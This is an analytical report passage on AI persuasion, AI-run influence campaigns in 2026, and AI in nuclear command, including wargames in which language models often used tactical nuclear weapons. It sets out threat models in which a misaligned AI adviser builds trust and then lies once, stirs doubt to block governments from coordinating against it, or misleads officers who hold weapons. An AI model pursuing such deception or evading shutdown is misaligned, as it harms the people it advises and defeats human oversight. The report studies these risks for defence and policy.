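On these assumptions, repetition would increase the effect only up to a limit. In reality, the effect does not fade at such a steady rate. If 60% of it disappeared every month, practically nothing would be left after ten months, but the follow-up found that about 14% remained. If every conversation had a small lasting effect and these effects added up, months of contact could move people much further than the formula suggests. The eight-week experiment found no sign of such a build-up, but it tested brief covert mentions, not repeated open conversations.

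### Warnings

A short warning about what a chatbot might be doing can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some of them first read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling people which side the model would take made no significant difference, and the warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

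A warning roughly halves the factor $d$. If it reduced the effect of the models that beat the debaters by the same proportion, that effect would fall from about 12.9 points to 6.7, slightly below what the debaters achieved with an unwarned audience.

The effect of a warning seems to depend on what it says. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to make people more wary, but a reminder that the machine may have a motive does.

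Participants read the warning shortly before a single conversation. People who saw the same notice every day might start to ignore it. A company could warn people about its own chatbot, but a hostile AI that contacted people through ordinary messages would be very unlikely to include a warning. It is also unclear whether a warning about political argument would help someone who had asked for advice about a medical problem or a business decision.

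### Could persuasion become superhuman?

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean that an AI is better than the best people at the same task. AI has already reached that level in text conversations with strangers. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* called AI "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader", but it was discussing the December 2025 results, before the contest with the debaters.

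The phrase can also mean an ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything, but no experiment has found anything close to this. With every setting at its most persuasive, the models in the December 2025 experiments would have moved people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and people who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. Persuasiveness also rose slowly with model size, and a hundred times as much computing power would add only about three points.

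That projection is reasonable for somewhat larger models that still only argue with a stranger for a few minutes. It is much less informative about a system that could plan over months, choose when to raise a subject and supply much of the evidence a person sees. Human psychology may limit how persuasive anything can be, but nobody knows where that limit is. Debating champions are a good benchmark for skill in argument, but people also influence each other in ways that have little to do with debating.

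*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) argued that the main limit on human persuasion was how much time people could spend with each other. Short exchanges with strangers rarely change what people do, while friends and partners probably have much more influence. An AI that spent hours a day with millions of people might therefore have a very large effect, even if it were no more eloquent than a friend.

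The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) argues that people will trust advanced AI because its advice is usually excellent and ignoring it leaves them worse off, so the usual picture of persuasion, a salesman working on a reluctant customer, doesn't apply. In the post's example, a politician's AI falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The AI has been right many times before, and the reports and messages that seem to confirm the claim also come from AI. The politician has no more reason to check this claim than any of the others. The post suggests only that such a system could get people to believe things that are somewhat strange and useful to the system, not that it could convince them that 1+1=3.

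An AI adviser would avoid much of what made covert persuasion weak in the eight-week experiment. The chatbot in that experiment had to wait for an opening and keep its remarks short, but a person who asks for advice provides the opening and may want a long answer if the decision is difficult. The fading of persuasion over time also matters less when the aim is a single action, because a payment or a dismissal stays in effect after the person has stopped believing the reasons for it.

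In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. Day by day, participants felt slightly closer to it, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalising the chatbot made little difference to most of this. By the end, participants felt more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. These results suggest that people come to rely on AI advice fairly quickly, but every participant used a chatbot, so something else could have changed their answers. The chatbot also wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so the study doesn't show that people would follow bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI that justified it badly.

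The eight-week experiment comes closest to testing a trusted system with a hidden aim. Covert persuasion had a larger effect on users who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 standard deviations) than on those who had not (0.021), but both effects were small and the difference could easily be due to chance. However, these users had used the chatbot for only a month, and nobody had asked it what to think about basic income.

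People who distrusted an AI adviser could check what it told them. The forum post proposes having AI systems with conflicting goals look for each other's lies, and preventing copies of one system from coordinating through a shared memory. It also says people probably wouldn't check very often, since those who did would fall behind competitors who trusted their AI. That worry is plausible for everyday decisions, which are too numerous to verify, but less convincing for rare and serious ones, such as dismissing a senior official, where an hour spent consulting an independent source is a small delay compared with the harm a mistake could do. The harder problem is that a patient system could be honest for years and lie only once, so its past record would give no warning. People would therefore have to check high-stakes advice even when they had no reason to doubt it.

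## Covert influence campaigns and pressure on decision-makers

An AI could also use a covert influence operation to reach people who would never knowingly take its advice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) counts deceptive attempts to influence either public opinion or political outcomes as covert influence operations, so persuading people is only one possible aim.

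An operator may instead want people to think that most others already agree with something, which can sway people whom no argument would persuade. It may want people to distrust courts, journalists or election officials, without caring what they believe instead. Or it may want to stop people from acting together, for instance by keeping them arguing about whether a problem exists.

A hostile AI would probably gain most from preventing a collective response, because it needs nobody's support and, once running, will continue until people agree to stop it. It could survive even if almost everyone disliked it, as long as they could not agree on what it had done or who should deal with it.

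Small doubts can be enough for this. Suppose seven governments decide separately whether to restrict a system, and the restriction works only if at least five of them adopt it. If each adopts it with probability $q$, the chance of success is

$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{7-k}$$

At $q=0.9$ this probability is 97%. If doubts about the evidence lower $q$ to 0.7, it falls to 65%, even though each government is still more likely than not to act. The numbers are invented, and real governments consult one another, so one determined government might persuade the others to act. The example also assumes that five governments must act. If one company could switch the system off by itself, doubt elsewhere would matter much less. Distrust is also hard for an AI to use well, because people who believe nothing they read have little reason to believe what an AI tells them.

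### Networks of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a *Science* article by 22 researchers, is the best-known warning about AI-run influence operations. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared aims while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms.

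Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule. This made them easier to catch, since detection relies largely on spotting accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. A swarm of AI agents could run accounts that differ in tone and habits and stay in an online community for months. The agents could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that worked.

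The main danger that Schroeder and colleagues describe is a false consensus. People treat agreement among strangers as evidence, which is reasonable if the strangers reached their views separately. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is true, and that strangers are twice as likely to repeat it if it is. After $n$ independent strangers have repeated it, the odds that it is true are

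$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 2^{\,n}$$

Posts from five independent strangers raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 20% to 89%, or odds of 8 to 1. But the reader can't tell if one operator controls all five accounts and would have posted the claim whether or not it was true. In that case, the posts are no evidence, and the reader should still be at 20%.

There is already evidence for some of this. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted people's deep-seated beliefs, and deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people) in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human visitors. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect training data for AI.

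Most of the harms are forecasts, which the article says depend on how platforms rank posts and what they reward. It describes no swarm that meets the whole definition. One forecast, directly about misalignment, is that large groups of agents might develop their own norms and abandon the constraints their designers gave them. A swarm that a person had launched could then serve aims that nobody chose.

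The article's main precedent is the 2016 campaign in which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content. Schroeder and colleagues think AI can overcome the limits of an operation that depended on human labour, but the result is equally consistent with labour not having been the main limit.

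### Is supply the bottleneck?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier took that second view in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), a commentary that argued fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, yet made up a small part of what most people saw. Its main consumers were a minority with strong political views and little trust in institutions, who already had more of it than they could use. They didn't expect better fakes to matter much, because crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them. They also doubted that personalised messages would add much, and the small effect of personalisation in later experiments supports them.

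Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told reporters in 2024 that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, getting the material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024). In an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2025, operators posed as Latinos on social media. Their typical posts got 150–350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

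The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the argument for swarms is also largely about distribution. Agents that joined communities and won followers would build the audience that earlier operations lacked. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an artificial persona can easily earn attention and trust. Attention is limited, so many swarms would have to compete with one another as well as with people. Schroeder and colleagues accept that users might retreat to established outlets and familiar names, and that platforms have a commercial reason to act before too many users leave.

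The demand-side argument seems strongest when applied to mass persuasion through fake accounts. It is less reassuring about harassment, which needs no mass audience. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI personas could drive a scientist or politician out of public life before anyone realized the abuse was artificial. The argument also applies poorly to chatbots that people choose to consult, since demand for their answers is already high.

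### What campaigns achieved in 2026

People directed every campaign in the 2026 record, so the record shows what AI adds to a human operation, not what an AI could do alone. OpenAI rates the operations it finds on the six-level Breakout Scale. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), an operation at level 1 stays within one community or platform, while one at level 6 triggers a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. At level 4, material has spread from social media into other media.

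| Operation | Level |
|---|---|
| Five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 | None above 2 |
| Iranian accounts posing as Latinos, 2025 | 1 |
| Russian promotion of a supposed research institute, August 2026 | Low end of 3 |
| Iranian comments on social media, October 2026 | 2 |
| Articles by invented journalists, from the same Iranian operation | 4 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the same people, using the same AI, did much better when they placed articles in real publications that already had an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how they used ChatGPT to polish articles and write to editors on behalf of seven invented journalists. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, dating from July 2025 to October 2026, at roughly a dozen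 small and medium-sized outlets. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one outlet that shared them had nearly two million Facebook followers. By contrast, the operation's comments mostly got a few likes, many from its own accounts.

Follower counts don't show how many people read the articles, though, and nobody knows whether the articles changed any reader's mind. The operators judged their success by a worse measure, the number of views on the posts they commented under. OpenAI called this measure misleading.

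Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). If Linvill is right, Simon, Altay and Mercier underrated the value of quality, because better writing got the operators an audience that fake accounts had not.

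The Russian operation in the same disclosure reached further, with less help from AI. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. They ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Its local employees wrote most of its original material, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. The operators also claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one of these events. After Polish media reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland. According to NPR, OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found, because a political figure responded in public. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing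 to do with, so their reports are poor evidence of what they achieved.

Russian activity in the United States drew more attention. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted fabricated videos accusing Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual assault. Linvill and several research groups attributed them to a Russian operation known as Storm-1516. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that one video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports more than 1.3 million views for one post.

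It is hard to say how many of these viewers were real people. Meduza cites a Bloomberg investigation of another Russian network, which posted deepfakes of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Its clips could reach 200,000 views in an hour and then get no more, with almost no likes or reposts, because the network had inflated the count. The Talarico figures may also be inflated, so they are not a reliable count of the people who saw that video, although large accounts with real followers did share it.

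AI products repeated the accusation, which was new. Almost a day after it appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot presented the claim to users who asked about it, according to tests by the monitoring company NewsGuard. The sources that AI Overview cited did not mention the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* blames a "data void", the period before journalists have published anything reliable about a new claim. Jessica Brandt, who wrote it, thinks a falsehood seems more authoritative when a chatbot gives it as an answer, but she also says the Russian operators may have just been lucky. It is not known how many people asked about the claim and received the false answer.

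The effect on votes is unknown too. Measuring it would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the fakes. Linvill told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", and that such operations can more easily reinforce what people already believe. Representative Jim Himes, who had seen a classified intelligence report on foreign meddling, said there was no indication that any country had been able to interfere with voting itself.

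A smaller campaign concerned AI policy. OpenAI reported in June that accounts linked to China were testing messages against building American data centres, drawing on existing worries about energy prices. It found no evidence that the messages spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts. A hostile AI would also have a stake in this debate, but it would presumably want the data centres built.

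### Influence on a few people with authority

Reach matters far less when a campaign targets one official. The demand-side argument also applies less, because officials have to read what they are sent at work, whether they want to or not. But an official rarely acts alone. Colleagues ask questions, procedures take time, and many important decisions need a second person's approval.

The value of a second signature depends on how independent it is. Let $p$ be the chance that a false case would convince any one official, and $s$ the chance that the two officials rely on the same source and so are right or wrong together. The chance that both approve is

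$$s\,p + (1-s)\,p^2$$

If $p$ is 10% and the officials are independent, the chance is 1%. If they rely on the same AI-written briefing half the time, the chance is 5.5%, so the second signature cuts the risk by 45% instead of 90%. A government that used one AI system in many offices could therefore lose much of this protection to common-cause failure without changing its procedures.

Known attempts by human impostors have had mixed results. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister. Cardin became suspicious of the questions, ended the call and alerted the authorities. Earlier that year an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fakes.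 Seeing what looked like colleagues had apparently reassured the employee. Checking a request with a colleague therefore helps only if the requester does not control the channel used for the check.

Both deceptions relied on a false identity, and the requests would have been unremarkable if genuine. The deceptions are therefore weak evidence that an AI could talk an official into something plainly disastrous. Influencing one person could cause a catastrophe only if that person also had the power to make a vast and irreversible decision quickly. Few civilian officials have such power. The Polish politician, for example, could suggest an entry ban but not impose one. The obvious exception is a commander who has to judge a possible false alarm in a military crisis.

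### How AI companies treat manipulation

Two leading AI companies have made opposite decisions about whether to test for manipulation as an extreme risk. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets the capability levels at which the company expects to need stronger safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. DeepMind classes this as a misuse risk and deals with misaligned systems separately, though a misaligned system could use the same ability.

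OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. OpenAI dropped the category in an April 2025 revision and said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's choice has some merit. The campaigns of 2026 depended on access to an audience, which a test of the model alone cannot measure, and investigators found two of the campaigns through the operators' use of ChatGPT. But investigations of customers take place after release and are aimed at customers who misbehave, so they are less suited to finding a model that pushes its own aims on users who have done nothing wrong.

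DeepMind's threshold should prompt earlier testing, but it is hard to apply. Experiments measure how far people's opinions shift on a scale, and no one knows how large a shift would amount to severe harm. AI has already shifted opinions more than champion debaters did, but that is weak evidence of how much a model could sway a minister or a panicking public. Schroeder and colleagues want leading developers to submit their models to standardised persuasion tests, which would make models comparable even if nobody could say which score was dangerous.

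### Finding campaigns and answering them

Platforms can look for accounts that act together instead of judging whether each post is true. This becomes harder as AI personas grow more varied, and genuine protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar messages. Mistaking real people for bots would itself spread distrust. Schroeder and colleagues therefore aim to make manipulation harder to carry out and easier to discover, not to prevent all of it. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts raise the activity figures that bring in revenue. X suspended the account behind the Talarico videos by late the following day, but one video had already recorded more than half a million views.

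Provenance data, which records where content came from, could help people judge a video before anyone has investigated it. A Californian law now requires companies to attach such data to images their AI generates and to offer free detection tools. Tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, suggest that chatbots are a poor substitute for these tools. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that every AI tool tested produced convincing election fakes and most chatbots could not recognise AI-made content, including their own. They still failed to spot AI-generated images after the law took effect.

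The same researchers found that six chatbots consistently refused to endorse well-known false claims about elections. The apparent conflict with the Talarico episode may arise because familiar falsehoods have years of published rebuttals, while a new one has none. Chatbots may therefore be least reliable in the first hours of a crisis, when people most need accurate information.

Requiring proof that an account belongs to a human creates problems because millions of people lack identification, criminals can take over verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Even a perfect record of who made something would not expose an AI that misled people under its own name with true but selective facts.

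AI companies have disclosed operations that outsiders had missed or not attributed, and their detailed reports let newspapers and platforms remove what the operators left behind. But a company can see only what happens on its own services, and an operator it bans can switch to a rival's service or an open model. According to Iran Journal, OpenAI had blocked all the Iranian accounts by August 2026, but the latest article appeared in October. OpenAI could not identify who was behind the operation, which resembled the work of a firm that runs campaigns for clients.

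Independent media can hinder influence campaigns, but they can also spread them. NewsGuard and other fact-checkers quickly exposed the Talarico fake. The Iranian operation, however, reached its audience through outlets that published people they had never met. One of them, the American site Daily Kos, told NPR that the invented author had posted in a community section that its staff do not review in advance. Larger newsrooms can check more carefully, but they too must choose between speed and certainty when an event is sudden.

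Official channels could carry more authority than any of these, if governments use them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that the Trump administration has scaled back efforts to limit foreign disinformation. Cooperation with states and industry has also weakened (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). Private researchers named the likely source of the Talarico videos within 24 hours, but a week later the American government had still named nobody (洪, 2026, *干擾美國期中選舉 俄羅斯特工植入深偽影像*). Private groups can trace a video, but they can't order an AI system's owner to shut it down, and they have no emergency broadcast system. Governments have their own credibility problem, since, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, politicians are often among the most prolific sources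 of misleading information. A warning about a hostile AI would be easier to believe if several institutions issued it after reaching the same conclusion separately, and if people could confirm it without asking an AI.

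## Nuclear escalation and control of armed forces

A nuclear war would be a catastrophe by any definition within hours. Whether an AI could start one depends on its method, and people who warn about AI and war often confuse three different claims.

| Claim | What has to happen | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes over weapons | It gains access that nobody gave it | Isolated systems, coded locks, launches that need several people |
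| An AI misleads the people who command weapons | Someone with authority believes a falsehood and acts before anyone corrects it | Separate sensors, direct contact with the adversary, forces that would survive a first strike |
| People hand decisions to an AI | A government gives the system authority, formally or by habit | Law, military doctrine, testing, officers who insist on deciding |

A takeover faces the strongest barriers, at least for nuclear weapons. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and a launch requires several people to act together. Governments adopted these precautions against thieves and mutinous officers, but the locks would work the same way against an AI.

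Locks on nuclear weapons don't protect against deception, because a deceived president still has the codes. Being able to wait does help, because a leader can then check whether a warning is real before responding. Leaders have that time if they know their country's submarines would survive an attack, but not if they expect to lose everything in the first strike.

AI could weaken this barrier without being connected to any weapon. The World Economic Forum (2018) described an early RAND paper on how computers might upset the basic rules of nuclear deterrence and lead people into devastating decisions. One concern was that AI might become good at finding hidden missiles. A country that believed the other side's AI could do this might fear losing its missiles and keep them ready to launch at shorter notice, even if the AI didn't work. The researchers also thought AI might eventually make fewer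 errors than people and so make nuclear war less likely.

A military could delegate control to an AI without being hacked or deceived. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, outline six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. An AI that makes a mistake could do the same damage as a hostile one.

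### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering. It was published by RAND, an American research organisation that helped to develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find one. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They gave no probabilities because they doubted that such forecasts were much use to policymakers.

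One sound scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three threats would not prove it, because an AI might use some other means.

The team assumed that an AI could somehow launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, which belong to nine countries. They concluded that some people would probably survive even then. Humans are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

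Famine would probably kill far more people than the explosions. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other researchers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to block sunlight for that long. Even under Xia's estimate, more than two billion people would survive, which is compatible with RAND's conclusion about extinction, but the disaster would still be worse than any in history.

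According to Scientific American, the team decided that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people, since it would have to go on acting against the survivors after society began to collapse.

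The team thinks an AI that lacked any of these four capabilities would fail. They found that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they could not rule it out because of the pathogen and geoengineering cases. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four.

The requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective seems too strict. Rendall and colleagues worry most about harm as a by-product, and an AI that took the world's farmland for some other purpose could cause extinction without aiming to. The other three conditions are more convincing, especially the need to operate without people, because present systems depend on people for power and chips.

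### What the extinction test leaves out

Critics object that the study leaves out the loss of human control and every catastrophe short of extinction. The full study treats two of the routes in the table, deceiving people with nuclear authority and gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems, as serious risks. It rules them out as extinction threats only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. Extinction is the wrong test for a government deciding how well to protect its warning systems, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity would be reason enough to protect them well.

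The critics also argue that conquerors rarely need to kill most of a population. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control over people in this way could then kill them by any means and over any length of time, so an estimate of how many people would survive one attack leaves out the main danger.

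This is a good reason not to treat the study as a general verdict on AI risk. The Dutch example is weaker evidence that such control would last. The bombing worked because a German army was already in the country, ready to occupy it. The Dutch government continued the war from London, and Allied armies liberated the country within five years. Bombing killed around 40,000 civilians in Britain in 1940 and 1941, but Britain did not surrender, in part because no army had landed.

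Nuclear threats have an even less impressive record. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attempts at military coercion over several decades and found that countries with nuclear weapons were no better than others at winning concessions. The weapons seem to be much better at deterring attacks, perhaps because a country that carried out a threat to win concessions would do so much harm to itself. An AI that relied on data centres would have a similar problem. Conventional forces matter because the AI would also need some way to make people follow its orders after they had given in.

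### Language models in simulated crises

To study how AI would behave with nuclear weapons, some researchers have had language models play the leaders of fictional countries. In an early experiment from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each led a nation for two simulated weeks, choosing from actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up arms. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

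The games soon became more realistic. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

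At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. "Tactical" here means limited use, mostly against military forces, while a strategic strike would hit the enemy's homeland. The models differed a good deal:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
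| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure is higher than any in the table because it is the share of games in which at least one player used the weapons. On average, individual players used them in about 76% of their games.

Players reached all-out war three times, but only one of these was a deliberate choice, made by Gemini. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a rule that simulated accidents changed it to all-out war. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen limited strikes, which it described as confined to military targets. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and the opponent was never told that a move was unintended.

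Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to go back to where the crisis had started, which made up about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. In some of these, its opponents had concluded from its earlier restraint that it was bluffing. Payne thinks the model's safety training may have raised its threshold for violence without ruling violence out. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios,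 which may explain some of the difference.

### Can games forecast a war?

These alarming results are poor evidence of how often an AI would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models defended fictional countries whose leaders had set personalities, and one leader was a risk-taker. In one scenario, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. Every game also had a winner, so a concession was more likely to lose the game than to save anyone.

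The models may also have treated the crisis as a game, in which losses are not real. Human wargames would be a better comparison than history, since no leader has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Reid Pauly studied records of American political-military games from the Cold War and found that senior officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when playing. This suggests that the game format alone does not explain the models' behaviour. In another study that Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was presented.

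Twenty-one games is also a very small sample, and developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. Newer models might be more cautious or better at winning.

The games show that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor guide to its restraint in another. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have called it too passive. That matters for any military that tests an AI adviser in exercises and then relies on it under pressure. But none of these models was hostile. Each played to win for its assigned country, so the games are evidence about what happens if people hand decisions to an AI or follow its advice, and they provide very little evidence about whether an AI would start a war for reasons of its own.

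### What a human added in 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

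Petrov doubted the warning for reasons the system did not take into account. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. An American first strike would also presumably involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate.

A short calculation shows how much that last point was worth. Let $a$ be the chance of an attack on a given day, $d$ the chance that the system raises an alarm if there is one, and $f$ the chance of an alarm if there isn't. After an alarm, the odds that the attack is real are

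$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Suppose an early-warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, an alarm is real only about 1% of the time. In a severe crisis, when that chance might be one in 1,000, the same alarm is real about half the time. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came in such a crisis, or close to one, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Now suppose that only one real attack in twenty would start with as few as five missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few. If the alarm in a crisis shows five missiles, the odds that it is real fall by a factor of twenty, and the probability drops from 50% to about 5%.

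An AI could do this calculation too, if someone had thought to include the size of the attack. Petrov applied common sense about what the enemy would be trying to achieve, which nobody had built into the system. A modern language model can draw on a great deal of information about nuclear strategy and might well produce the same argument. The case for a human is therefore weaker than when the alternative was a simple detection program, but a person still helps if their mistakes have different causes from the machine's.

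It would be unwise to count on another officer to act as Petrov did. He later put the odds of a false alarm at about even and believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. The decision was also not his alone, and his superiors might have waited for ground radar, which detected nothing.

In other cases people have made things worse. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot down two of them. The operators had very little time to question the system's output.

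Better warning systems could make this kind of doubt rarer. If false alarms fell from one day in a thousand to one in 100,000, an alarm on an ordinary day would be real about half the time instead of 1% of the time, and an officer would be right to take it more seriously. Having fewer false alarms would be a large benefit, but officers would get less practice at spotting them. They would also be less prepared if someone tampered with the system, or if the system itself tried to mislead them. A trusted adviser who lies once is a more serious problem here than in an office, because officers may not have time to consult anyone else.

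The best protection is probably a second source of information that does not share sensors, software or training data with the first.

### What the rules on human control cover

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said this together. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification.

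A month later, the annual American defence act made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act mentions the validation of messages from commanders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions aren't binding.

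The ban on machines launching nuclear weapons may be the easiest part to keep. No leader wants to lose control of the country's most powerful weapons, so governments have a strong reason to follow the rule even if nobody can verify that they do. The Soviet Union came close to an exception in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, but by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to take the last step.

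AI offers clear advantages in warning and advice, unlike in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It can sort through satellite images and intercepted messages much faster than analysts can, and a country that refuses to use it might fear being caught by surprise. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the launch decision. A president could follow it and still receive an AI's judgement that an attack is under way, with only minutes to choose from a list of responses that an AI has ranked. Ronald Reagan complained in a memoir that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

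In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise covers warning and advice, though each government decides for itself which actions are critical. China and Russia did not join it.

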